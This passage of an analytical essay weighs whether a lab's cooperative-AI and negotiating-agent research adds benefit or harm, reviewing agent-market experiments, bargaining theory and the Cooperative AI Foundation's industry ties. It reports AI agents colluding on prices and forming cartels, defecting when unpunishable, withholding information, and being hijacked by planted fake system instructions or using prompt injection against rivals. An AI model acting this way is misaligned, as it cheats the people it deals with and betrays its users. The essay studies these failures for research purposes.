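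People who assess their own projects may find such a difference too easily. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* warns that most of the ways research might advance safety have not happened yet, so such an argument can support any conclusion. Researchers will tend to conclude that their existing work is good on balance. The formula makes this easy, because modest changes to two uncertain numbers can switch its result from harmful to beneficial.

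Even informed people who argue in good faith can disagree by enough to change the sign of the net impact. The midpoints of Christiano's and Habryka's guesses about how much ChatGPT sped up advanced AI differ by a factor of almost five. In the example with a net impact of +1.8, a fourfold error in s_C is enough to cancel the gain.

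## Which cooperation problems does commercial development leave unsolved?

The counterfactual share of the lab's benefit, s_B, can be high only for problems that companies would not soon solve themselves. Companies mostly improve what their customers pay for, so the problems they leave unsolved are likely to be those whose solutions mainly help people who did not buy the agent.

### What customers pay for

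Economists distinguish the private return on an innovation, what its developer earns, from the social return, what everyone gains in total. Suppose a company can add one of two features to its purchasing agent. One makes negotiations break down less often, which helps both suppliers and users. The other only gets users lower prices at the suppliers' expense.

| | Fewer breakdowns | Lower prices |
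|---|---|---|
| Gain to users | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Gain to suppliers | $250,000 | −$400,000 |
| Gain to others, such as workers who lose shifts when a delivery fails | $50,000 | $0 |
| Development cost | −$300,000 | −$300,000 |
| Net gain to society | $200,000 | −$300,000 |

The company cannot charge users more than a feature is worth to them. It would lose at least $100,000 on a feature that prevents breakdowns, but it could earn up to $100,000 on one that gets users lower prices. So it builds the second feature, even though that leaves society worse off.

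Critch applied similar reasoning to AI in a 2020 interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. He expected companies to make AI systems reliable and responsive to what their customers want, because both are profitable. He thought problems that are both hard and unprofitable would stay neglected, and his main example was getting systems that serve different parties to cooperate. He compared this to pollution, where a driver gets to work on time but bears hardly any of the harm from her exhaust because it is spread so widely.

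Critch thought a government could settle a conflict between Uber's and Waymo's self-driving cars by setting rules for both, but that no regulator could do the same between countries. He also worried about failures for which nobody in particular is responsible. His example was a patient who gets a large bill because the clinic, doctor and insurer each left it to someone else to check that the insurance covered the visit.

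### What platforms have reason to supply

A marketplace can often close this gap because it can charge both sides. In the example, a platform that collected $200,000 from users and $250,000 from suppliers would cover the cost of preventing breakdowns and keep $150,000. A platform that takes a fee on every sale loses that fee when a deal falls through, and it loses customers if cheating is common, so it has reason to supply reputation scores, fraud control and a way to settle disputes.

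Firms such as Forter and Accertify already sell retailers fraud prevention that covers AI agents, and AP2's signed mandates give both sides evidence if they disagree about an order. Shopping sites introduced such services for human traders long before AI agents existed.

This argument is convincing for trade within one marketplace. But a platform gains little from good conduct outside its own marketplace, and it may not want to share its reputation records with rivals. It may also favour whichever side of a trade brings it more money. If it takes a percentage of each sale, it can profit from a cartel among its sellers, as long as the higher prices make up for the lost sales. And when two governments' agents negotiate over a border, no platform owner has authority over them.

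### Are newer agents more loyal to their users?

Experiments can help show which failures companies will fix. If a failure shrinks as companies release better models, a lab that works on it mostly makes the improvement come sooner. If the failure persists, somebody has to work on it directly, but a company may do so if the failure costs its customers money. A persistent failure therefore raises the lab's counterfactual share only where nobody else has a good reason to pay for a solution. None of the experiments below used the models that companies were selling in December 2026, so their scores are evidence about trends, not current ability.

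*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, is the most realistic test of a whole market. It simulated assistant agents buying meals or contractors' services from agents that represented businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer valued a suitable order at twice its average price, but got nothing from an order that was missing even one required item or amenity. For example, if an order cost $20 on average and the agent paid $18, the customer gained $22 if the restaurant met every requirement, but lost $18 if it lacked the outdoor seating the customer required.

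When each assistant received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. The assistants did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves. A marketplace sells more when its search works well, so companies will probably fix this.

Some businesses in the simulation tried to manipulate the assistants. They claimed fake awards, invented reviews, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants or planted text disguised as a system instruction. The planted instructions often led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the dishonest business. OpenAI's later GPT-4.1 mostly resisted, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely. Critch would have predicted this, since customers won't pay for an agent that any restaurant can hijack. But two small open models from 2025 were still very vulnerable, so people who use cheap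 agents may go without this protection for longer.

Another failure, a bias towards the first offer received, did not shrink. Every model chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to manipulate, took it every time in some conditions, as did the older GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues conclude that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although in GPT-4.1's best case the advantage was only 4.5-fold. The competing businesses appear to have been identical. If so, taking the first offer did not harm the customer in the test. In a real market it could leave customers much worse off, and it would reward sellers for speed instead of quality.

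Customers' total gains also fell when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, by 4% with the older GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Still, this is weak evidence that charities need to step in, because the customer bears most of the loss and a marketplace could reduce the bias by holding offers for a minute and presenting them together.

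The results for budgets are similar. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain with each other over electronics, vehicles and houses. Only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a spending limit that ranged from 20% below that cost to 20% above the retail price. GPT-3.5 exceeded its limit in 6.3% of cases and the small model Qwen2.5-7B in 11.8%, compared with 2.2% for GPT-4.1 and 0.5% for DeepSeek-V3.

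The improvement was not steady, since GPT-4o-mini broke its limit less often than the newer and stronger o3. But o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and the DeepSeek models never paid more than the retail price, while every other model sometimes did when its budget allowed. These overpayments often came after the seller asked the buyer's agent for its budget and the agent revealed it.

### What happens to the other side

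More capable agents do not treat the other party better. When DeepSeek-R1 bought from GPT-3.5, it paid 14% less on average than when it bought from another copy of itself. Zhu and colleagues say the seller earned 14% less, but that figure is the fall in price, so the seller's profit would have fallen by more. Weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer did. These figures come from only 39 negotiations, the ones that all the pairings completed.

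Zhu and colleagues also compared six sizes of the same model, and the larger ones generally got better prices as both buyers and sellers. The negotiations were zero-sum, so a stronger agent gained money only at the other side's expense. If both sides upgrade, both pay for the upgrade and neither gains an advantage. Companies still have a strong incentive to sell upgrades, and Project Deal suggests that people who get worse deals may not notice.

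The lab cares more about missed deals. o3 got the best prices overall, but as a seller it closed fewer deals than average at every budget level, including those where the buyer could afford a profitable price. GPT-3.5 closed more deals than average but made very little on each. An agent can therefore get better at securing a good price without getting better at reaching agreement.

Sellers lose profit when deals fail, though, so they have reason to want agents that reach agreement often as well as get high prices. GPT-4.1 did both, and its total profit was about 13 times that of GPT-3.5. This suggests that commercial demand will reduce missed deals where owners can see the lost profit. It will do less where owners see only the prices of completed sales, which make a tough agent look successful.

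Instructions can also affect how often agents agree. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between those agents. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, which isolates the effect of the instructions but doesn't show whether newer models do better.

Agents instructed to be warm, meaning friendly and attentive to the other side's needs, reached agreement more often than cold ones. When there were several issues to trade against each other, as between a landlord and a tenant, warm agents also earned more for their own side. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, they got less from the deal than cold agents did.

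The owner's interest and the common interest therefore only partly overlap. An owner who expects talks to break down should choose a warm agent, but one who is almost sure of a deal may do better with a tougher one. Vaccaro and colleagues also discuss prompt injection (text that tricks the other side's agent) among the strategies that proved effective, and an owner may pay for that too.

In Project Deal, by contrast, aggressive instructions made no significant difference. That trial was far smaller and could easily have missed a modest effect. If the larger study is right, a paragraph of friendly instructions can prevent some breakdowns in simple negotiations, so others will very likely find the same improvement without the lab.

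### Price collusion

Collusion between sellers differs from the failures above because it benefits the agents' owners. In a 2024 study by Gonczarowski, Shorrer and Fish, cited by Bansal and colleagues, language model agents set prices for competing firms and arrived at prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Much simpler learning programs had done the same in earlier research.

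These results show that collusion can arise, but not whether it becomes more or less common as models improve. It probably won't disappear by itself, because a seller has no commercial reason to train its agent not to collude if collusion raises profits, unless the seller fears prosecution or its customers notice. The Claude agents that formed cartels in Vending Bench Arena stopped doing so after Anthropic changed their training, so developers may be able to remove the behaviour if they want to. But Anthropic was protecting its own reputation, and a firm that sells pricing software to petrol stations may not face the same pressure.

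### Do more capable models cooperate more?

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest test of cooperation across model generations, with 25 models from seven companies playing 38 games. The table shows how often models of the same size class from different generations cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Size class | Earlier model | Cooperation rate | Later model | Cooperation rate |
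|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% |
| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1% | GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |

Cooperation fell sharply in OpenAI's small models and rose sharply in Google's. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, and Anthropic's four larger models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. Affonso found that the company behind a model explained more of the difference in cooperation than the model's size or generation, and infers that training choices are the main cause. So nobody could have predicted from general progress alone whether the next model would cooperate more or less. This undermines the colleague's claim that cooperative behaviour would arrive anyway, but it also means a company can change the behaviour quickly if it wants to.

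Affonso overstates one practical consequence. He warns that a firm switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would meet 33 times as much defection, but by his own figures defection would rise from about 50% to 94%, which is less than double. The 33-fold figure compares the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, which is in a different size class.

Agents can also cooperate at similarly high rates for different reasons. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most games through round nine but never in round ten, when the other player could no longer punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Agents that trade once and never meet again can't punish each other later either, so an agent that behaves like Gemini 3 Pro could look trustworthy in a long test and still cheat a stranger. Reputation systems can reduce this risk, and platforms may well supply them.

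Cooperation in these games is also a poor guide to bargaining. Models that cooperated often in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not demand any less when they divided a sum of money. Cooperation scores can also depend heavily on how many earlier rounds a model is shown. In one of the dilemmas tested in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout cooperated 100% of the time with no record of earlier rounds, 0.7% with a record of two, 99.3% with three and 0% with five. The model answered without reasoning first, which made its behaviour especially unstable. A developer who tested only one of these lengths could have concluded either that the model almost always cooperates or that it almost never does.

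Some agents fail to cooperate even when they have nothing to lose by it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of the same model 20 rounds to complete tasks, each of which needed information that other copies held. The agents gave up nothing by sharing, and all were told to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that always asked for what it needed and always shared completed 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% of that number, o3-mini 50%, and the more capable o3 only 17%. Across the eight models tested, general capability had almost no correlation with the number of tasks completed, although eight is too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

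To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues first had the system send all requests automatically, so the agents only had to decide whether to answer. Output rose to 99% with Gemini 2.5 Pro but stayed at 15% with o3. When the system answered all requests instead, o3 reached 95%. The researchers conclude that o3 could do the work but withheld information.

Their explanation fits o3-mini less well. It had answered 95% of requests in the original test, yet its output fell from 50% to 17% when the requests became automatic. That drop looks more like the result of too many messages than of a refusal to help.

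Two simple changes improved the results. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that had withheld information, and explicit rules about what to do roughly doubled the output of those that had struggled with the tasks. A company that owns all ten agents bears the full loss from unfinished work and can easily make both changes. A charity therefore has little reason to fund a solution, even though more capable models did not show less of this failure.

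### Why capable agents may still fail to agree

Bargaining can fail even between agents that make no mistakes. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article by Torges for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two causes of such failures that greater intelligence need not remove.

A mixed-motive coordination problem arises when the parties could settle on any of several good agreements but disagree about which is best. Suppose two delivery firms, A and B, want to share a warehouse, and their agents must choose between two plans. Plan X gives A a gain of 8 and B a gain of 3. Plan Y gives each of them 5. If the agents insist on different plans, the firms don't share a warehouse and neither gains anything.

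| | B insists on X | B insists on Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists on X** | 8, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A insists on Y** | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

Plan X produces the larger total, while plan Y is more equal. If A's developer trained its agent to seek the largest total and B's developer trained its agent to accept only equal splits, the two agents will get nothing, even though both rules are reasonable and both agents understand the game perfectly.

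The agents could also choose at random. In the equilibrium where both do, A chooses X with probability 5/8 and B chooses it with probability 5/13. They then agree only 47% of the time, and their average gains are about 3.1 for A and 1.9 for B. Each would gain more if both settled on the plan it likes less.

B's agent might refuse a gain of 3 even when the alternative is nothing because, Torges argues, an agent known to reject unfair offers is harder to exploit. It might acquire this habit in training or by imitating people, or its developer might add it on purpose. The habit helps against a flexible opponent but is disastrous against an equally stubborn one.

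The lab's method for binding promises could help when the agents move in turn but do harm when they race to commit. If A's agent binds itself to plan X and B's agent sees this in time, B does best to accept 3. But each agent then has an incentive to commit first, and if they commit to different plans at the same moment, they lose the deal.

Cash payments make the conflict smaller. The firms could choose plan X and have A pay B some amount between 2 and 3, which would leave both better off than under plan Y. They would still have to agree on the amount, and Torges argues that the same problem recurs whenever parties try to settle a disagreement, because any rule for settling it favours one of them. In this example the problem is fairly harmless, since the firms disagree over a range of only 1 unit. Reliable payment systems, which companies are already building, should make many commercial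 disputes easier to settle in the same way.

The prior selection problem concerns beliefs rather than fairness. A prior is what an agent believes before it has evidence about the particular party it faces. Suppose a supplier's agent threatens to stop deliveries, which would cost the buyer 10, unless the buyer pays 4. The buyer should pay if it thinks the threat is more than 40% likely to be serious. The supplier's agent expects payment because it trained with opponents who would have put the likelihood at 60%. The buyer's agent trained with opponents who often bluffed, so it puts the likelihood at 30% and refuses. The supplier carries out the threat, and both firms lose business. If the supplier's agent had known the buyer's estimate, it could have asked for less than 3 and been paid.

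Torges thinks both problems are more likely between systems that different developers have trained separately. He supports this with experiments in which one person offers another a share of some money, and neither gets anything if the second person refuses. Western students' average offers were usually 42% to 48%, while the averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies also find less cooperation between people from different cultures than within one culture, but Torges regards this as weak evidence because people may simply distrust strangers.

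The evidence from language models is mixed. In Affonso's version of the same experiment, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50%, while OpenAI's newest models offered less and demanded more. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites work in which cooperation that depends on repeated play weakened when the players used different models. It also cites evidence that a model may propose an even split because it is the obvious choice, not because it is fair. That could help agents cooperate, since those that find the same choice obvious will often agree. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models may have more in common than Torges expected.

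Torges describes how companies could solve these problems without meaning to. They might adjust their systems after each failure until the systems cooperated, or they might all buy the same bargaining module from another firm because it worked well. Both seem likely for steel purchases, where failures are frequent and do little damage, but neither is dependable for a crisis between two governments' systems, where the first failure might be catastrophic. Torges thinks today's developers are better placed to agree on compatible designs than more capable systems would be later, because the developers can't yet tell whom each design would favour.

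### Which problems will demand solve?

Demand will probably lead companies to solve problems that cost the agent's own user money and occur often enough for the user to notice. These include resisting manipulation, staying within a budget, searching well and sharing information within one company's team of agents. For each of these, the probability *p* that others would solve the problem is probably close to 99%. If the lab has a three-month lead, its counterfactual share over a ten-year horizon is then about 3.5%.

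Companies may solve other problems late, or only for people who pay for the best agents. Users of cheap models may remain easy to manipulate for years. Deals between different owners' agents may keep failing where nobody counts the failures, and a seller's good reputation on one platform may not carry over to another. For these problems, how long companies take matters more than whether they eventually succeed. If they have a 95% chance of solving a problem within ten years, but would do so five years later than the lab, the lab's share of the benefit over those ten years is 52.5%.

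The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded some work of this kind. By December 2024 it had awarded $347,424 for measuring how well agents cooperate when their interests partly conflict, and $450,000 for a project that includes a benchmark of negotiation and deception by language models. It also awarded €172,000 for research on when agents learn to cooperate without their designers intending it, which could show how much cooperation would have emerged anyway.

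Commercial demand may worsen the problems that an agent's owner profits from. Sellers gain from collusion, users of strong agents gain from weak opponents, and whoever commits to a threat first can gain from it. Anthropic adds that businesses may learn to design their offers to catch the attention of AI agents, as they now do with people, without making anyone better off. Sellers would not pay for a public test that detects collusion, so one would probably have a high counterfactual share.

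## Can safety researchers make a risky direction respectable?

When the lab publishes its negotiating method, companies learn how it works. They also learn that people known for AI safety work thought it worth developing. This may contribute to legitimisation, in which a line of research becomes more acceptable or attractive because respected people or institutions take part in it.

The colleague's argument doesn't fit this effect well. A company can pay engineers to reproduce a training method, but they can't supply an independent safety organisation's approval, because approval means little unless it comes from people who might have refused. The company could still seek approval elsewhere, so replaceability applies to some extent. One refusal changes little if dozens of respected researchers would gladly lend their names, though it may change a lot if only three would.

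Legitimisation can therefore account for a small part of a project's gross harm but most of the harm the project adds. Suppose the method causes 5 units of gross harm, with a counterfactual share of 7.4%, and the lab's reputation causes 1 more unit by reassuring buyers who had been holding back. If few others could have reassured those buyers, the counterfactual share for that unit might be 60%. The method then adds 0.37 units of harm and the lab's reputation adds 0.6.

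These numbers are invented. To find out whether the effect is real, we need to know how it would work. Respected people might approve of a technology, draw new researchers into it, set its goals through benchmarks, or give ordinary product work a favourable label.

### Approval by trusted people

If safety researchers' approval matters, we should see customers, officials or company boards mention it when they decide to use or permit AI agents. Adoption should also rise most among those who had been hesitant.

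Some evidence suggests that officials listen to the field. In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation joined the consultation on the European Union's Code of Practice for AI and presented a short version of its report on the risks of many interacting agents. According to the foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2025), later drafts of the code included most of its proposed additions to the list of risks. This is the foundation's own account, and it shows officials responding to a warning rather than an endorsement. But if officials take an organisation's warnings seriously, it could probably reassure them too.

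Companies also seem happy to be publicly associated with the foundation. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced the $10 million funding call on the company's website and named the foundation as a partner. Google may gain some credibility from the association, but the announcement promotes research grants, not a product. Neither example shows that anyone accepted an AI agent sooner because safety researchers approved of it.

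### Recruitment and careers

Recruitment would increase risk if the field attracted people who would otherwise have done something else and who then took what they had learned to product teams.

The Cooperative AI Foundation tries to attract people to the field. Its 2024 summer school had 46 attendees, and 74% said it had made them more motivated to pursue careers in cooperative AI. Most attendees were about to start or had just started a doctorate on a related topic, so many would probably have entered the field anyway. The foundation also selected 16 people from 150 applications for its first PhD fellowships and 14 people for the next cohort, so the programme has not grown.

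Its income was not growing either, at least until 2024. These figures come from the Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, part of the official register for England and Wales:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £2.42m | £1.97m | £2.37m |
| Total spending | £0.09m | £2.35m | £1.73m |
| Grants to institutions | £0 | £1.80m | £0.75m |

The 2026 joint funding call, worth up to $10 million, exceeds the foundation's total income over those three years. Google may have followed the foundation after it made the subject respectable, or it may have noticed the problems once its own agents began to interact with other companies' agents. The timing of Google's funding is consistent with both explanations.

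The careers of prominent researchers are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Dafoe now works at Google DeepMind, and Noam Brown moved from the CICERO project to OpenAI. But most of the eight people who wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* already worked at DeepMind. Because an AI company helped create the field, the fact that cooperative AI researchers work at AI companies doesn't show that their work in the field led them there.

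The foundation could run a better test using its fellowship applications. It judged 30% of the 150 applications, or 45, to be relevant and of high quality, and offered places to 16 people. Five years later, it could compare the jobs of those 16 with the jobs of the 29 or so good applicants it turned down. Groups this small would show only a large difference, but the foundation could combine several cohorts. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025) acknowledges that many of its grants are for unfinished projects, so their long-term impact is still hard to judge.

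### Benchmarks and contests

A benchmark can set a field's goals. If a cooperation benchmark were setting them, companies would report their scores on it and train their models to raise them. This would be harmful if the benchmark rewarded skill at getting agreement regardless of how the agent got it.

The foundation's Concordia Contest shows how such a goal might spread. In late 2024 it invited people to build language model agents that cooperate in text-based worlds like those of tabletop role-playing games. The contest attracted 878 submissions from 197 participants, and 15 did better than the best baseline agent. The foundation mainly wanted to build a community of researchers, so the contest was also a form of recruitment. The foundation's accounts of the contest begin by saying that contests "have long been a driving force behind AI progress", and a critic would worry about this one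 having that effect.

Google DeepMind maintains the software on which the contest ran, so a company could easily use what the entrants learned, though that doesn't mean any company did. The contest shows that a benchmark can direct the effort of almost 200 people for a few months. That is enough to influence a small field, but it has very little influence over an industry.

How a contest awards points may matter more than whether it takes place. If entrants are ranked against each other, an agent can win by lowering its rivals' scores, even in a contest meant to encourage cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation published an article on avoiding such "spiteful incentives" in July 2026. The lab could also subtract points for harm to outsiders, so that two sellers' agents could not raise their scores by fixing prices.

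### A favourable label

The word "cooperative" sounds good, and the field defines it broadly. In its accounts, the foundation describes cooperative intelligence as methods for achieving or improving cooperation with other AI systems or with people. A purchasing agent that closes more deals fits this description whether or not it is safe, and so does a company's team of agents that divides its work efficiently.

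If companies were exploiting the safety label, we would expect them to describe ordinary product improvements as safety work, or safety funders to pay for such improvements. Companies have had little need to do this so far, because they can sell agents on price and convenience.

Academics who need grants have a stronger motive to describe their work as cooperative AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation received more than 350 grant applications in 2024. By the end of the year it had funded three, for £657,000, and revisions were pending on two more. Some applicants may have redescribed work they already wanted to do. But many applications may just have been weak, or the foundation may have explained badly what it wanted, and it made its guidelines more specific for 2025. In either case, the low success rate suggests that calling work cooperative AI isn't enough to get a grant.

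A funder can check whether the safety label is accurate by asking researchers to report general capability and the safety measure separately, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. This should be feasible for cooperation, since capability and teamwork were almost unrelated in Yadav and colleagues' experiment.

### The foundation's ties to industry

The Cooperative AI Foundation lists six trustees, three of whom work for large technology companies: Dafoe and Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was on the planned board in 2021 and remained a trustee until March 2025. Four of the seven advisers also have positions in industry: Brown at OpenAI, and Joel Leibo, Edward Hughes and Natasha Jaques at Google DeepMind.

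On a favourable reading, these ties give the foundation influence. Its strategy includes working with leading AI laboratories so that they use the field's findings. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*, Graepel leads a Google DeepMind team that studies what may follow artificial general intelligence. A charity without such contacts might publish excellent tests that nobody at a company looks at.

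On a less favourable reading, the foundation depends on the companies it might need to criticise. Trustees make the final decision on any grant above £50,000, so people employed by AI companies help choose which problems get large grants. This can matter even if they act in good faith, because someone who spends every day at Google DeepMind will find some questions more interesting than others, and may not think of the ones that would embarrass the company.

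The joint call brings a company further into these decisions. It cites a Google DeepMind paper as one of three that inspired it, and the Cooperative AI Foundation tells applicants that the partners will consider proposals jointly. For-profit companies can't lead projects but may take part in them. The call also excludes research that aims to promote a particular law or policy. This restriction is common for charitable money and needn't reflect Google's wishes, but it limits how far grantees can press for rules.

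Companies had little financial influence over the foundation before this call. Nearly all of its 2024 income was $3 million from Macroscopic Ventures, part of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million. The foundation instead depends on a single donor, whose employee Jesse Clifton is also a trustee. The chair, Gillian Hadfield, is an academic. Fernández Ashman (2026), in *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, reports that the first chief executive comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

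In August 2026 the foundation also published Anderson's article criticising dangerous behaviour by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents. However, neither company had an employee on the board by then. An equally detailed article about a failure at Google or Microsoft would be better evidence of the foundation's independence.

The two readings can both be true. A company changing a model or a standard because of the foundation's work would be evidence of influence, and a shortage of grants on topics that its trustees' employers dislike would be evidence of dependence. The foundation could help outsiders judge by publishing summaries of rejected proposals, with the applicants' consent, and by stating which trustees took part in each large decision.

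### What geoengineering research suggests

Climate scientists have argued for years about a similar worry over solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. Many people fear that studying it will make it seem normal and weaken support for cutting emissions. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care to avoid a danger when they expect to be protected from it. Researchers have tested for this effect in experiments.

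*Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* (Merk and Wagner, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested messages on about 340,000 people on Facebook. Some messages discussed solar geoengineering or removing carbon dioxide from the air, and others were ordinary climate messages. The experiment then measured whether people supported a large American environmental charity. Mentioning geoengineering mostly made them neither more nor less likely to do so. The exceptions involved extreme messengers and extreme framings.

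Support for one charity is a narrow measure, and other researchers have designed experiments that could detect effects it would miss. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* reports one with a representative sample of 2,284 Americans. One group read about solar geoengineering, and two control groups did not. Participants could then give real money to climate charities and click on links to climate petitions. They also said whether they supported a carbon tax and whether they intended to reduce their own emissions.

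Both experiments tested what people do after hearing about the technology, while *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* tested what they do when they can use it. Groups played a game in which members could pay to reduce the risk of a shared disaster, as countries can by cutting emissions.

The Facebook result should lower our confidence that merely discussing a risky technology makes people careless. It is much less informative about legitimisation in AI, because the participants were members of the public who saw messages on a website. The future of negotiating agents depends more on a few thousand engineers, executives, investors and officials, who may hear respected colleagues discuss the subject for years. Gernot Wagner, one of the two researchers behind the Facebook experiment, similarly told Anthropocene Magazine that in his own field public opinion "matters a lot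 less than what vested interests want" (*Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?*, 2024).

People worry that geoengineering will replace emission cuts, whereas critics of cooperative AI mostly worry that the research will speed up the deployment of agents. An experiment that found no such replacement would not rule out a speed-up. The closest parallel to replacement would be a company cutting its other safety work because it had funded some research on cooperation.

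The two technologies are also at different stages. The debate over solar geoengineering is still largely about whether it deserves research funding, so scientists' approval could decide whether a serious programme exists. Companies already sell AI agents. This difference favours the colleague, because scientists' approval matters less once a technology has funding.

The finding about extreme messengers is perhaps the most relevant, because it suggests that a message's effect can depend on who delivers it. The worry about trusted endorsers depends on the same idea. But the finding applies only loosely, because an extreme messenger is not the same as a respected one. A better experiment for AI would show purchasing managers the same negotiating agent with and without a safety organisation's name attached, and ask them to choose a supplier.

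### Making demands for rules respectable

Critch argues that early research can help a rule pass by legitimising demands that AI companies behave better, whereas the worry here is that research legitimises the technology itself.

Governance demands are social and political pressures for AI to have, or avoid, certain effects on society, such as the demand that AI be fair. They differ from the demands of customers, who pay for what they want. Once one company satisfies a governance demand, others can no longer claim that doing so is impossible. Researchers can remove that excuse earlier by publishing at least the beginnings of a solution before any company has a reason to look for one.

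Suppose a competition authority wants to stop pricing agents from colluding. Companies reply that nobody can tell a secret agreement from ordinary competition between agents that watch the same market. The lab then releases its test, which detects 80 of 100 cartels that researchers planted in a simulated market and wrongly flags 2 of 100 honest groups of sellers. The authority can now ask companies to use the test. If one marketplace adopts it and stays in business, the others will find it harder to call the demand unreasonable.

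Critch's rule against exaggeration would require the lab to report the 20 cartels its test missed as prominently as the 80 it caught. Otherwise companies could cite a passing result as proof of innocence, and the test would legitimise the agents instead of the rule.

The replaceability argument is weak here too, but this time that counts in the lab's favor. Companies that benefit from calling a demand impossible have little reason to prove themselves wrong, so much of this benefit might not occur without the lab. The case is stronger for some parts of the lab's work than for others. Critch's examples of helpful research include fairness, interpretability (making a model's reasoning understandable to people) and computational social choice (using algorithms to combine many people's preferences into a group decision). He gave computational social choice 7 out of 10 for helpfulness, far more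 than multi-agent reinforcement learning. By his ratings, the lab's test is much more helpful than its training method.

Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, objected that Critch seemed to welcome governance demands as they actually arise, even though many are unjust or do nothing for safety. Large firms sometimes capture their regulator and obtain rules that favor them over newcomers, and people may restrict legitimate activities they don't understand. Filan particularly disliked Critch's praise of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, for giving humanity a bargaining position against technology companies. He thought this confused Europeans with the institutions that govern them. In his view, such a law changes who controls a company, and we should ask whether the change is an improvement.

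Filan accepted part of the case. He thought that letting more people make demands of AI companies would probably be better for avoiding extinction than leaving control to a board or employees alone, because almost everyone wants humanity to survive and outsiders may judge the dangers of a company's technology with less bias than its staff.

Critch replied that he valued the GDPR because it started governments deciding how companies' systems may reason about people. Restrictions on access to data could lead to restrictions on using the data to deceive or manipulate. He defended fairness research in the same way, arguing that people fight less when things are fairer, and that having technical researchers think about fairness mattered more than having the ideal definition of it. But he agreed with Filan that researchers should support only legitimate demands and should not assume that most demands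 are legitimate.

Filan's objection is sound and applies to the lab. Suppose a large marketplace lobbied for a rule that every negotiating agent must pass the lab's test, and the test cost $200,000 to run. The marketplace could easily afford this, but a small rival might have to close. The lab would have helped legitimise a barrier to competition in the name of preventing collusion. The lab could reduce this danger by making the test cheap to run and checking who benefits from a rule before supporting it.

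### How much legitimacy is left to give?

Safety researchers can add very little respectability to the protocols that connect agents. Salivio (2026), in *Agentic AI foundation names David Nalley as Board Chair*, reports that the foundation, an industry body, added 97 organisations in February 2026, bringing its membership to 146. Its members include cloud, payment, telecoms and security companies, and its new chair is an executive at Amazon's cloud business. A safety researcher who joined one of its working groups would not make agent protocols any more respectable. The same is probably true of teams of agents with a single owner.

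Companies can invest heavily in something that people still don't trust, as they have with shopping agents. Agents that buy or bargain are limited more by a lack of trust than by a lack of funding. An endorsement from a respected safety organisation could increase that trust, so it is most likely to speed up deployment for these agents. The effect isn't necessarily harmful, because an accurate endorsement may also lead buyers to switch from worse agents to better ones.

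Safety researchers could still lend legitimacy to agents that make binding promises on behalf of rival firms or governments, because few organisations have committed themselves to such systems. A defence ministry considering one would probably care a great deal about what independent experts thought. Researchers who work on this problem should expect others to treat their participation as approval unless they explain what they would not support. For example, a lab could publish a design for promises that need both sides' consent and state in the same paper that it has not shown the design to be safe for military use.

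## Does it matter morally that someone else would have done it?

Suppose the colleague is right that the lab's paper would add very little harm. The colleague would still have to show that the harm should therefore count for little in the lab's decision. Philosophers have debated this inference since the 1970s, mostly using examples about weapons and killing.

### George's job offer

The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife supports the family, which puts a strain on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on whatever George decides, and that if he refuses, the post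 will go to a rival who would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

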